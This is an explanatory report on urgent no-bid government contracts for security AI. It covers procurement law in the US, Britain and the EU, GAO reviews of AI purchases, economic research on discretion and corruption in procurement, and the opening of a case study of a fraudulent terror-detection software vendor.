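# Urgent direct awards for security AI and the oversight they bypass

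## Direct awards and the checks they remove

A direct award is a government contract that officials give to a supplier without competition. American sources also call it a sole-source, no-bid or noncompetitive award. Most governments treat competition as the normal way to spend public money and keep direct awards for exceptional cases, such as when a flood or a war leaves no time for bids, only one firm makes the product, or an open call for bids would reveal a secret. Defence ministries, border agencies and police forces can often cite one of these reasons. Some of what they buy is now artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that matches faces or picks out possible targets in satellite images.

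Competition tends to hold prices down. It is also when officials compare products, ask suppliers for evidence and record the reasons for their choice. An agency that skips competition may also skip these checks, depending on the legal route it takes.

### From requirement to payment

In an ordinary purchase, officials first write down what they need and find out who sells it. They then issue a solicitation, a document that sets out the requirement, the contract terms and the factors they will use to judge offers. Firms send proposals. Evaluators assess whether each firm can do the work and whether its price is fair, negotiators settle the terms, and a contracting officer signs the contract. Officials then supervise the work, pay for it and close the contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes this sequence for the Pentagon in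 *Defense Contracts* (2024).

Competition is the first of six checks. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, US agencies must let every "responsible" firm bid unless an exception applies. Judging whether a firm is responsible requires vendor vetting, meaning checks on the supplier itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), a responsible firm has enough money for the job, can meet the schedule, has satisfactory records of performance and integrity, and has the necessary skills and equipment. These conditions cover the firm rather than its product, so a company can meet all of them and still sell a system that does not work.

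The product can be tested at several points. Officials may ask for a demonstration during evaluation. Before use, a weapon or command system may go through operational testing, in which its intended users try it in realistic conditions and someone other than the developer judges the results. Software also needs an authority to operate, a formal decision that it is secure enough to run on a government network, but this doesn't establish that its answers are correct.

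A bid protest is a rival supplier's formal challenge to the way an agency awarded a contract. It depends on publication, because a rival can hardly challenge an award it has not heard of. Firms can protest to the agency, to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. A protest to the agency or GAO generally freezes the contract until a decision, but in court the firm has to persuade a judge to order a halt. In one case that the Congressional Research Service describes, GAO upheld a protest because the Department of Labor gave rivals eight days to show that they could run a job-training centre in Kentucky, then signed with the existing operator before the eight days were up. Only a firm with a direct economic interest in the contract may protest, so a traveller whom a face-matching system misidentifies cannot.

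Audits are the last check and often happen years after payment. GAO and the inspectors general, who oversee each agency from within, can examine a direct award as freely as any other contract, but they depend on whatever records the buyers kept.

### The American routes

The 1984 act lets an agency skip competition in seven cases: when only one responsible firm can meet the need; when the need is of "unusual and compelling urgency"; when the agency must keep a factory or research capability alive, or hire an expert for a legal dispute; when an international agreement requires a particular supplier; when another statute does; when disclosing the need would compromise national security; or when the head of the agency decides that skipping competition is in the public interest. Two other fast routes fall outside the act's general rule. Agencies can place orders under existing umbrella contracts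 with one or more firms, and some can use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from the normal procurement rules and are used mainly for prototypes and their follow-on production.

| Route | Who can compete | Written justification | Who can protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one responsible source | One firm, unless a rival shows that it can do the work | Before the award; public within 14 days | Firms that could have bid |
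| Urgency exception | As many firms as is practicable | Before or after the award; public within 30 days | Firms that could have bid |
| National security exception | As many firms as is practicable | Before the award; private if posting it would harm security | Firms that could have bid, if they learn of the purchase |
| Order under an umbrella contract | Holders of that contract, or a single holder | Needed when one holder gets the order unopposed | In general, only holders |
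| Other transaction agreement | Depends on a separate statute | None under the ordinary rules | GAO hears only challenges to the use of the authority |

Vendor vetting, testing and audit still apply under all of these routes. A contracting officer who uses the urgency exception must still determine that the supplier is responsible, and software must still get its authority to operate. In practice, though, these checks are weaker, because evaluators have no other product to compare with the one offered, and a deadline too short for competition also limits the time for trials.

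A US agency explains and approves a direct award in a written justification. The agency must name the exception it is using, show why it applies, describe its market research or explain why it did none, and determine that the expected price is fair and reasonable. It does not have to say whether anyone has tested the product. Who must approve the justification depends on the size of the award. A contracting officer can approve one alone up to $900,000, while the most senior procurement official must approve one above $90 million, or above $150 million at the Pentagon.

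The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* sets the conditions for the urgency exception. It is the current text of the competition rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook. Under this exception, officials may limit the number of bidders only if not doing so would seriously injure the government, "financially or otherwise". They may not cite their own lack of planning as the reason. For contracts above $350,000, the work may last no longer than the emergency and the time needed to arrange a competition, up to a maximum of one year unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances. Officials may write both the justification and that finding after the award if writing them first would cause unreasonable delay. They must post the justification within 30 days of the award unless doing so would compromise national security or create other security risks,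 so a security agency can lawfully keep its justification private.

Nobody has defined urgency any further. The Congressional Research Service lists uses of the exception including the COVID-19 pandemic, hurricanes, an emergency declared at the southern border and preparations for the country's 250th anniversary. Agencies also use it for "bridge contracts", which keep an existing supplier working when the next competition is late. Earlier GAO audits found that the delays behind many of these contracts were foreseeable or preventable, and that some of the contracts followed one another for years, so the rule against citing poor planning as a justification is evidently not always enforced.

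Judges also tend to defer to agencies. After a tornado in Kentucky, the US Army Corps of Engineers gave one firm a 100-day contract to clear debris, and a rival, Ceres Environmental Services, sued. The Corps had recorded that a full competition would take six to nine months and even the quickest limited competition at least 30 days, which was too long with debris blocking emergency services. The court found that reasoning rational and upheld the award. It asked whether the agency had a rational basis and had followed the rules, a test that is easier to meet than showing that competition was truly impossible. The same test applies to software contracts.

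The national security exception covers only purchases in which the solicitation itself would reveal something harmful. The State Department used it for hotel rooms in Kyiv, because a public call for bids could have endangered staff travelling there in wartime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the older regulation said that an agency could not use the exception merely because a purchase was classified or the work required access to classified information. The *FAR Overhaul* omits that sentence. The statute still refers only to disclosing the agency's needs, so the narrow reading should hold, but contracting officers will no longer find the warning in the regulation. An agency that wants a direct award for intelligence software will more often say that only one firm can supply it.

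Two cloud computing orders, neither for AI, show how such a claim arises. The Pentagon's information systems agency wanted to move a Navy command's systems to a new cloud and gave Amazon Web Services a $75.7 million order under an umbrella contract, without asking the other contract holders to bid. The agency's justification estimated that using another supplier would cost $75 million and cause at least 36 months of delay. G2 Ops, a small firm that supported the existing cloud, protested. In GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), decided on 13 February, GAO refused to hear the firm's challenge to the justification because G2 Ops did not hold the umbrella contract. It rejected a separate claim that the order relied on the firm's own technology. A companion decision six days later, also called GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), concerned a $64.6 million order to Microsoft, for which the estimated switching cost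 was $80 million and the estimated delay was the same. GAO accepted that G2 Ops could protest this order, since the firm argued that the work was legally its own, but denied the protest.

Neither decision examines whether the switching estimates were sound. Both describe lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because switching has become too costly or slow. Here lock-in was the legal ground for another direct award. G2 Ops also objected that the new cloud had no authority to operate. GAO found nothing in the record to support this and added that, even if true, it would not have entitled the firm to the work. Protests determine who should get a contract, and whether the system is ready is mostly irrelevant to that decision.

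Other transaction agreements remove even more checks, because most of the FAR does not apply to them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) explains that their flexibility can ease concerns about intellectual property, slow awards and special accounting systems among firms that seldom sell to the government. It also warns that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. The Pentagon used such agreements, each with a $200 million ceiling, for four leading AI companies in July 2025. Most importantly, the Pentagon's statute lets an agency that chose a prototype's maker competitively give the same firm the production contract without a new competition, once the firm has successfully completed the prototype. A small competition over an early version can therefore decide a much larger purchase. Whether anyone independently tests the product before that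 purchase depends on how the agreement defines success.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, also permits direct awards on listed grounds. Urgency counts only if it is extreme and unavoidable, which excludes emergencies that the buyer caused or could have foreseen. A British authority must normally publish a transparency notice before it signs, even in an urgent case, whereas an American agency can post its reasons a month afterwards. The British authority must also check whether the supplier falls under the act's grounds for exclusion, such as serious misconduct. A separate exemption can release an authority from all these requirements, to the extent that the authority decides national security requires it.

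The European Union's 2009 defence procurement directive lets a buyer negotiate without a published notice when a crisis, or extreme urgency that it could not foresee, leaves no time for the normal deadlines. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union takes precedence over the directive. It lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with arms production or trade, even if this means not applying the directive at all. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article narrowly and expects the state to prove that it needs the exemption. The measures must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military, which is awkward for AI software that armies, police forces and private companies all use.

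### How much money and how much time

In fiscal 2025, US agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service, almost $278 billion of that, or 35%, went to contracts awarded without full and open competition. The share has stayed between 31% and 38% since fiscal 2015. For most of this money, more than $199 billion, agencies claimed that only one responsible source existed. They cited urgency for $4.0 billion.

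Agencies' commitments under the urgency exception then jumped to $18.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026, with the Department of Homeland Security behind almost all of the rise. The only recent precedent is the pandemic, when urgency awards peaked at $40.8 billion in fiscal 2021. These totals cover everything from ship repairs to respirators, and the AI share can't be determined from them. They may also miss some direct awards, because the researchers counted a contract as competed when the database field for exceptions was blank, and the database has separate codes for uncontested orders under umbrella contracts.

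GAO's figures on defence purchasing allow a partial test of the argument that direct awards save time. For all awards above $250,000 in fiscal 2022, the median time from solicitation to signature was 31 days with competition and 35 days without. Among stand-alone contracts worth $50 million or more, competed awards took longer, with a median of 262 days against 207 for uncompeted ones. A year earlier, competed awards were faster, at 235 days against 268. Stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more, competed and uncompeted together, took a median of 322 days over the four years GAO studied.

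Direct awards do not reliably save time, at least between solicitation and signature. The comparison is rough, because agencies compete different things from the ones they award directly, and many of the direct awards in it were not urgent. The median of 207 days is therefore weak evidence of how fast a determined buyer can move. The comparison also leaves out the planning and market research that come before a solicitation, which seem to cause much of the frustration over buying AI. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the ordinary rules can take two years to award, including market research and an approval process that can last a year. At that pace, they said, agencies are no longer buying innovation. The complaint is strong, since makers replace AI products every few months, but it is largely about approvals, which an agency could shorten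 while still asking three firms to bid.

### Why AI is harder to check

AI systems change after delivery because suppliers keep updating the models. Even without an update, their accuracy can fall as conditions move away from the training data, a problem engineers call model drift. One test before purchase therefore proves less than it would for most goods. A truck, for example, will be much the same a year later, with wear that mechanics understand. The buyer of an AI system needs a continuing right to test it, and the contract has to include that right.

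GAO's auditors found these difficulties when they examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the cases for variety, so the results do not describe federal AI buying in general, and they did not compare direct awards with competed ones. The review describes the checks that any AI purchase needs and what happened when buyers in a hurry left them out.

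The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI, software that produces text, to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long to meet FEMA's deadlines, so officials placed an order under an existing one. This was quicker, but it limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features. The rules did not exempt FEMA from testing, but the existing contract's terms had been written for something else. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

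Project Maven shows a similar loss of accountability. Maven is a Pentagon program, now with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible. They then could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they expected, because the contracts did not specify them. Later contracts added measures of model performance. The program also began giving several suppliers small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger purchases, which allows some comparison between suppliers without a long initial competition.

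Officials at every agency GAO interviewed also reported too little access to data scientists and engineers. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide what criteria to use in choosing a supplier. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet. A buyer without experts or standard tests relies on the seller's account of the product. A direct award excludes rival bidders, who have a motive to find flaws in that account.

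Data rights determine who can check a system later and who else can run it. A buyer that lacks rights to its own data or to a model's outputs may be unable to share results or change suppliers. FEMA could not share a damage-assessment model's findings with federal and state partners because it had not obtained certain rights when it made the award. Its staff also noticed that the model had trouble telling different kinds of dwelling apart but did not document this, and an undocumented fault is hard for the next buyer or an auditor to find. The agency then renewed the service for another year before retiring it. GAO's central finding was that none of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. All four agreed to change that.

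### The rules for buying AI, and the systems they leave out

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), issued in April as memo M-25-22, sets rules that address these problems for most civilian purchases by the US government. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and contracts must let them regularly monitor and evaluate the system afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves. This data should resemble the data in real use, and the supplier should not have access to it, so that it cannot tune the product to the test. Agencies may let the supplier run the tests, but must watch closely and ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts must also settle data rights and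 protect against lock-in, for example by providing a way to move data and models to another supplier. Every AI system that runs as a government information system needs an authority to operate before deployment.

The memo contains no exemption for direct awards. An agency that cites urgency to buy AI for a benefits office has the same duties as one that holds a competition, although a hurried buyer could use the word "practicable" to argue for doing less. The Office of Management and Budget did exclude AI bought as a component of a national security system, and it exempted the intelligence agencies entirely. In federal law, national security systems include those used for intelligence or military command and control and those integral to weapons, but not routine administrative systems such as payroll. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so one department can make both exempt and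 covered purchases. A targeting system is exempt, but Homeland Security's immigration software is not exempt merely because officials call the work security.

The systems whose errors could kill people therefore depend on other rules, which were under revision in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, blamed earlier administrations for slow adoption and for dependence on single suppliers. It calls for "rigorous" testing of AI across the national security agencies, and for contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would address unannounced updates, at least on paper, but the memorandum left the details to later documents. Officials had 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national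 security systems, which had to be consistent with the civilian rules only as far as they judged appropriate. They had 120 days to revise purchasing so that agencies could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers, and to submit standard methods for testing those models, but the memorandum does not require the faster purchasing to wait for the tests.

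## What statistical studies of contracts found

Economists have compared the prices, winners and results of many thousands of contracts to find out what officials do when the law lets them choose a supplier freely. The main studies cover Italian public works, purchasing in Hungary and the Czech Republic, and small and medium-sized contracts of US federal agencies. None of them examines AI contracts separately. Most compare strict competition with looser competition, in which officials invite a few firms or collect informal quotes, so their findings apply only partly to direct awards.

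### Comparing contracts on either side of a limit

Officials tend to skip competition when a job is urgent, unusual or secret. If such contracts turn out badly, the job itself may be the cause, so simply comparing direct awards with competed ones can mislead. Many researchers avoid this problem by comparing contracts just above and just below a legal limit, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a country requires open bidding above €100,000. A road repair worth €101,000 is much like one worth €99,000, so if prices change abruptly at €100,000, the rule is the likely cause.

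Rules that apply above a set contract value rarely change how officials handle every contract, and researchers have to allow for that. US defence agencies must advertise contracts above $25,000 on a government website, but they may also advertise smaller ones and can claim exemptions for larger ones, including on grounds of national security. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, found that the share of contracts advertised rises from about 30% to 50% at the $25,000 threshold, while the average number of bids rises by about 0.4. Only a fifth of contracts are advertised because of the rule, so the effect on those contracts must be about five times larger, or two extra bids each. The paper's full calculation gives 2.3.

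The design fails if officials can decide which side of the limit a contract falls on. An official who wants to hire a particular firm can value the job at €99,000. The contracts just below the limit then include those that officials wanted to steer to particular firms, so they no longer resemble those just above. The usual sign is bunching, meaning too many contracts just under the limit and too few just over it.

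Contract values often bunch just below procurement limits. In Hungary, a reform let buyers avoid an open auction for contracts they expected to be worth less than a set amount. Szucs, in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found a sharp break in the number of contracts at that amount and concluded that agencies set the expected values strategically. According to *Below the radar*, by the Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo, contracts priced just under the limit had brought well-informed firms almost 6 billion forints (about €20 million) since 2011. Palguta and Pertold also found bunching at Czech limits.

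American officials keep contracts just below thresholds too, though not necessarily to favour anyone. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2019) studied federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below a certain value, officials can use simplified procedures, which let them work from informal quotes instead of writing a formal evaluation plan and scoring proposals against it. When that value was $100,000, contracts clustered just below it. After the government raised it to $150,000, they clustered just below $150,000 instead.

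Carril found the same pattern among offices that bought only once from a given firm in a year, which were unlikely to have been splitting large purchases into small ones, a practice the rules forbid. The higher limit also led to about 4,100 additional contracts a year, worth more than $500 million, whereas an end to splitting would have reduced the number. Some officials had apparently been shrinking purchases, or giving them up, to avoid the paperwork.

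Researchers can reduce how much bunching distorts their estimates. Carril and colleagues estimated that the surplus just under the $25,000 limit was modest, at 12% of the normal density of contracts there. They then recalculated their results assuming the surplus contracts were the best or the worst in the sample, and separately left out the contracts nearest the limit. The main findings held. Even with these corrections, the design measures a rule's effect only on contracts close to the limit, so a jump at $25,000 is poor evidence about a contract for $25 million.

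### Who wins when officials choose

The Hungarian evidence counts most against discretion, the freedom of officials to decide whom to invite and how to choose. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2024) found that discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with connections. Szucs combined the timing of the reform with a mathematical model of how buyers pick a procedure, because buyers who avoid auctions may differ from those who hold them.

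Researchers have looked for the same kind of favouritism in Italy and the Czech Republic. Baltrunaite and co-authors found that after Italy gave municipal officials more discretion, politically connected firms won a larger share of public works contracts and the winning firms were less productive. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined Czech construction contracts around changes to the legal limits in 2012 and 2016, using data on firms' political ties and productivity. It also found that contract values clustered. But political ties are an imperfect measure of favouritism, because a well-connected firm may also be good at its job.

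Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020) used a more direct measure in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, which covers more than 200,000 Italian contracts for roads, bridges and public buildings awarded between 2000 and 2016. They listed the owners and top managers of the winning companies, and Italy's domestic intelligence agency searched a confidential police database to see which of them had been investigated for corruption, embezzlement, abuse of power or offences in public auctions. Firms with at least one such person had won 17% of the contracts.

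The study compared contracts awarded by the same public body, adjusting for the year and the contract's size. When officials invited at least as many bidders as the law required, investigated firms won almost exactly as often as in open auctions decided on price. When officials invited too few, investigated firms' chance of winning was about 2 percentage points higher, an increase of 12%. The chance rose by about half as much in contests that scored bids on things other than price, since officials can write the scoring to suit a favourite. In one case that reached Italy's highest court, a municipality had specified a particular brand of machinery.

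Inviting too few firms is the closest thing in these data to an urgent award. The study acknowledges that a real emergency or a lack of qualified firms can explain it, so it isn't proof of abuse. If many of these contracts were real emergencies, the true effect of misused discretion is larger than 12%.

The police files are also an imperfect measure of corruption, because an investigation is not a conviction. Firms with a convicted owner or manager won only 1.7% of the contracts. A repeat of the analysis using convictions showed a similar pattern, but most of the differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. Investigations also tend to begin with a complaint from a losing bidder. Contracts with few bidders have few potential complainants, so the files may miss corruption in the contracts for which officials invited the fewest firms.

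Italy also loosened its rules between 2008 and 2011 by raising the contract value below which officials could invite bidders, eventually to €1 million. The share of contracts awarded by invitation rose from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. In 83% of these contracts, officials still invited the legal minimum number of firms. Decarolis and colleagues calculate that, as a result, investigated firms won only 0.05% more contracts, while delays fell by 14%. This is the best evidence that a government can shorten its procedures without much more corruption, provided that several firms still compete. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) kept that conclusion in the published version.

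The finding comes from comparisons within each public body, and other differences between the jobs could still affect it. An earlier version of the work, by Pinotti, Decarolis and colleagues, used the threshold design. The later paper is inconsistent about whether that design would be reliable. A footnote reports no distortion of contract values, but the main text reports sorting around every limit in every year.

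Officials under investigation were about 9% more likely to use the two riskier methods, but public bodies with at least one such official used them about 8% less than other bodies did. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that higher authorities restrict discretion where they expect officials to abuse it. If so, a town may make few direct awards because they distrust its officials, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean the town is honest.

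Emergency purchasing has received less study. Gallego, Prem and Vargas used contract records from Colombian municipalities during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments relaxed purchasing rules to spend quickly. Municipalities that a statistical model had rated as prone to corruption shifted further towards noncompetitive contracts than others did, especially for goods and services related to the crisis. The study is a closer match for urgent AI purchases than the research on roads, because the need and the time pressure were real, but it doesn't measure whether the goods worked. A weak administration may also rely on direct awards because it can't organise anything else in time.

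### Why lighter rules can bring better work

Carril found that American contracts did better under the lighter procedures. The clearest evidence comes from contracts worth $100,000 to $150,000, which were subject to the full rules only until the government raised the limit. After the change, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800, or 32%, and delays fell by 5.7 days, or 7%. Officials also terminated slightly fewer contracts. On an index that combines five such measures, the improvement was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

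Part of the improvement could come from a change in what agencies bought, since the higher limit also led officials to make purchases they would otherwise have dropped. Carril argues that this would instead understate the improvement. If strict rules work, they should stop the most wasteful purchases, so the purchases added under the higher limit should have been worse than average. The results also barely changed after adjusting for product type and purchasing office.

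The likely explanation is that officials know things about suppliers that formal rules don't let them use. A contracting officer may remember, for example, which firm responded when something broke. Strict procedures can also favour firms that are good at writing proposals. Consistent with this explanation, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo found that discretion in Italian public works made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly but did not worsen the outcomes they could observe. Repeated wins can reflect favouritism or a buyer keeping a good supplier, and contract records seldom show which.

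Whether discretion helps therefore depends on what officials want. Carril estimated from prices and performance that officials who shared the government's aims handled more than 82% of purchases, and that the full rules added an average of $12,800 in compliance costs per contract. Because those officials handled so many purchases and compliance was so expensive, the estimated best limit was $345,000. The same calculation would give a lower limit for a country where more officials favour their friends. Differences in officials' aims probably explain much of the disagreement between the American and Hungarian results. However, the 82% comes from a model, and nobody observed what those officials were trying to do.

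### When the cheapest bid costs more

Wider competition can also attract the wrong firms. The study by Carril and colleagues is the most relevant to defence purchasing, although it covers only contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000. Its sample is about 86,000 contracts that the US Army, Navy and Air Force awarded between fiscal 2015 and 2019. All were open to some competition, so the study measures the effect of more bidders and includes no direct awards.

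Advertising a contract lowered the winning price by an average of 6%, but it also brought in winners from further away, who did worse work. Among firms with several contracts, advertising raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points and the share with delays by 5.0 points, though the second estimate is less certain. In comparisons of each firm only with itself, the effects shrank to 2.2 and −1.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Performance therefore fell because advertising changed which firms won, not because the same firms did worse when they faced more rivals.

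The type of purchase matters a great deal. The increase in overruns and delays came almost entirely from the quarter of contracts that were hardest to specify in advance, such as medical services and the running of facilities. For fuel, timber or medical supplies, a buyer can describe the product completely and then take the lowest price. The authors combine the two effects in a simple formula:

final price = winning bid × (1 + overrun as a share of the bid)

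In a made-up example, an agency could invite a firm it knows, which would bid $100,000 and overrun by 5%. If the agency advertised the job instead, an unknown firm would bid 8% less.

| Invented example | Known firm | Unknown firm, job hard to specify | Unknown firm, simple job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | $100,000 | $92,000 | $92,000 |
| Overrun | 5% | 18% | 6% |
| Final price | $105,000 | $108,560 | $97,520 |

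Advertising saves $7,480 on the simple job, but on the job that is hard to specify, the bid that looked $8,000 cheaper ends up costing $3,560 more. The agency breaks even if the unknown firm overruns by about 14%. It sees only the bids when it signs the contract, so a saving at award is weak evidence of a saving overall.

Carril and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of a rule that took account of complexity. The cheapest policy was to advertise nearly all contracts for fully specified products and relatively few complex ones. It would have cut costs by 1.5%, or $104 million a year. Carril and colleagues also found that buyers preferred local suppliers for reasons unrelated to price or overruns. Buyers valued a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a local winner about as much as a 4.6% price cut. That preference could reflect convenience, habit or corruption, but the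 data are not enough to determine which.

Coviello and Mariniello studied a similar advertising rule in Italy and found more favourable results, with more bids, lower prices and no effect on delays. Differences between the two settings could explain this. Italian contracts already attracted an average of 36 bidders, against 3.5 in the American sample, so a few more made less difference. Most of the Italian auctions also excluded very low bids and chose a winner near the average, whereas the American offices almost always took the lowest quote that met the specification. The rules did not require those offices to collect records of past performance for contracts of this size.

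The study gives only limited support for direct awards, because more bidders did harm under a method that chose on price and did little to examine quality. An agency that tests each product, or checks how each firm performed on earlier contracts, could keep the extra bidders and screen out the bad ones. A direct award avoids unknown bidders, but an agency that has not vetted the chosen firm has no particular reason to expect better work.

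### Red flags and what they can detect

Most countries have nothing like the Italian police files, so researchers and auditors often look for red flags, which are features of a contract, such as a single bidder, that are associated with corruption but do not prove it. Campaigners have also applied this method to Britain's pandemic contracts.

*Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns* (Wachs, Yasseri and colleagues, 2018) built a typical corruption risk index from 20,524 contracts of 169 Hungarian towns. The index is the average of eight flags: a single bid; a direct award or an invitation-only contest; no published call for bids; unusually long conditions for taking part; a very quick or very slow decision; little time to bid; criteria other than price; and changes to the call after publication. Each flag counts as one if present and zero if not, except that a moderately short bidding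 period counts as a half.

One test of the index compared 35 towns involved in a street lighting scandal with other towns. The EU's anti-fraud office had reported "serious irregularities" in contracts that the 35 towns gave to a single company. Those towns scored an average of 0.30, against 0.28 for the others. They had used a closed procedure or received a single bid for 64% of their contracts, compared with 58% elsewhere. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, but too small for anyone to pick out the 35 towns using the index.

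Such tests are difficult because researchers rarely know for certain which contracts were corrupt. *Validating corruption risk measures* (Gnaldi and Del Sarto, 2023) describes three ways around the problem. Some researchers check whether other flags predict single bidding, which assumes that single bidding is itself a sign of corruption. Others check the flags against police investigations, which few people are allowed to see. Gnaldi and Del Sarto instead tested whether 15 flags in Italian data tend to occur together, as they should if they all reflect the same underlying risk. The flags fell into separate groups that measure different risks, so adding them into a single total can obscure which risks are present. This method also can't establish that flags occur together because of corruption.

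A known cartel allows a firmer test of warning signs, at least for collusion between bidders. Tóth (2023) examined contracts from a Hungarian case and found that cartel contracts were less likely than others to attract more than three bids. That result was robust, but suspiciously round winning prices, another common warning sign, gave a clear result in only one of three subsamples.

Flags are more useful when analyzed across many contracts. In their review, *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption*, Villamil, Kertész and Wachs (2022) report that the share of contracts with a single bid correlates with survey measures of corruption across countries and regions. They also stress that no number of flags can prove that a particular contract was corrupt.

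The problem is worse for urgent awards, because the flags are features of the legal procedure itself. A lawful emergency contract with one firm has a single bid, a closed procedure and no published call. Those are three of the eight flags in the index that Wachs and colleagues used, so the contract scores 0.375, which is higher than the average for the scandal towns. An auditor could only compare urgent awards with each other, using other evidence such as the supplier's age, ownership and experience.

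The index counts criteria other than price as a warning sign, so it would also flag a careful purchase of AI. In Italy, such criteria were associated with more winners being investigated. But an agency needs them to compare systems on accuracy, security or error rates across groups of people, and under the US rules for civilian AI purchases, agencies are supposed to test systems before choosing one. The best protection is probably to set and publish the tests and their weights before any bids arrive, since it is hard to tailor such a test to a favourite without leaving evidence.

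### How far the findings apply to AI

The contracts in these studies are very different from the AI purchases that raise the most concern. The Italian works contracts averaged nearly €1 million, and the American studies concentrate on contracts below $300,000. Each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million. Both American studies leave out research and development. They also cover only stand-alone contracts, so they miss orders under umbrella contracts, such as the one FEMA used to buy its planning tool. The Italian data exclude secret military contracts.

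The studies' findings about officials probably apply to security AI better than their findings about prices. Officials who adjust a contract's value to avoid a limit on road repairs can do the same for software, and connections help a supplier as much in one market as in the other. The Italian result on the number of invited firms is also relevant, because agencies using the American urgency exception must already approach as many firms as is practicable. Asking three or four suppliers to bid within days would be closer to the invited contests that worked well in Italy than to the ones that did not.

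The argument that officials should rely on their own judgement applies less well to buying AI, because it assumes that they can recognise a good supplier. A buyer of cleaning services learns within weeks whether the floors are clean, and can use that knowledge when choosing the next supplier. The AI buyers that GAO interviewed were short of experts and standard tests, so they may have as much discretion but much less knowledge to guide it.

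AI systems also resemble the complex services for which more bidders led to more overruns. That could be a reason not to have many bidders compete for AI contracts on price alone, but the evidence is indirect. The study measured complexity by the average overruns on small contracts in each product category, and an AI system can stay within budget while making errors that nobody notices.

These studies record prices, delays, overruns, changes to contracts, terminations and the identity of the winner, but none measures safety. Carril compared such measures with quality ratings for 390 federal information technology projects and found that contracts with fewer problems tended to belong to better-rated projects. But those ratings are based on things like how often a system was available or how quickly staff resolved complaints, so a face-matching system could do well on all of them and still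 misidentify people.

For AI contracts, some of the measures might rate better oversight as worse performance. Carril counts a change to a contract after signature as a sign of poor performance, because renegotiation usually means trouble. An agency that amends an AI contract to add independent tests, or ends it because the system failed one, would score worse than an agency that never tested the system.

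## Security technology bought on unchecked claims

Contract records rarely show whether a product does what its seller promised. This was the main question in three security purchases, and the buyers paid without a reliable answer. A programmer in Nevada sold US agencies software that supposedly found terrorist messages in television broadcasts. A British company sold Iraq a hand-held bomb detector. Rhombus Power, a Californian company, sells AI to the US military and says it can predict attacks and invasions. The bomb detector did not use AI, and the Nevada software long predates today's AI systems. Those two failures are well established, but much of the evidence about Rhombus is still disputed.

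### Hidden messages in television pictures

In December 2003 the US government raised its national terror alert from yellow to orange. CIA analysts believed al-Qaeda was sending instructions through Al Jazeera, the Qatari news channel. According to the journalist Gary Younge, they thought they had decoded dates, flight numbers and coordinates for targets that included the White House, Seattle's Space Needle and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people. Airlines cancelled about 30 flights, some between Paris and Los Angeles. PBS reports that President Bush ordered certain flights grounded after speaking with the French government. According to a Daily Mail story relayed by NDTV, there was talk of shooting airliners down.

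The messages came from Dennis Montgomery, a programmer at eTreppid Technologies, a small software company in Reno. The journalist Aram Roston identified him in Playboy six years later. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009), Roston found that Montgomery had convinced the White House, the CIA, the Navy, the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the Senate Intelligence Committee.

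Roston also reported that Special Operations Command gave eTreppid a no-bid contract worth $30 million in 2004 for video compression and target recognition software. NDTV valued Montgomery's contracts at more than £13 million, or roughly $20 million. The $30 million may be a ceiling rather than the amount paid. Less is known about how the CIA paid for the Al Jazeera work.

The claim had some technical basis, because people can hide a message in a picture by making changes too small to see, a technique called steganography, and software can look for traces of it. But such software often raises false alarms. Memon, an expert, told NBC News for its June 2005 report *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003* that he would not "bet the farm" on it. Television networks also routinely hide harmless digital watermarks in their pictures.

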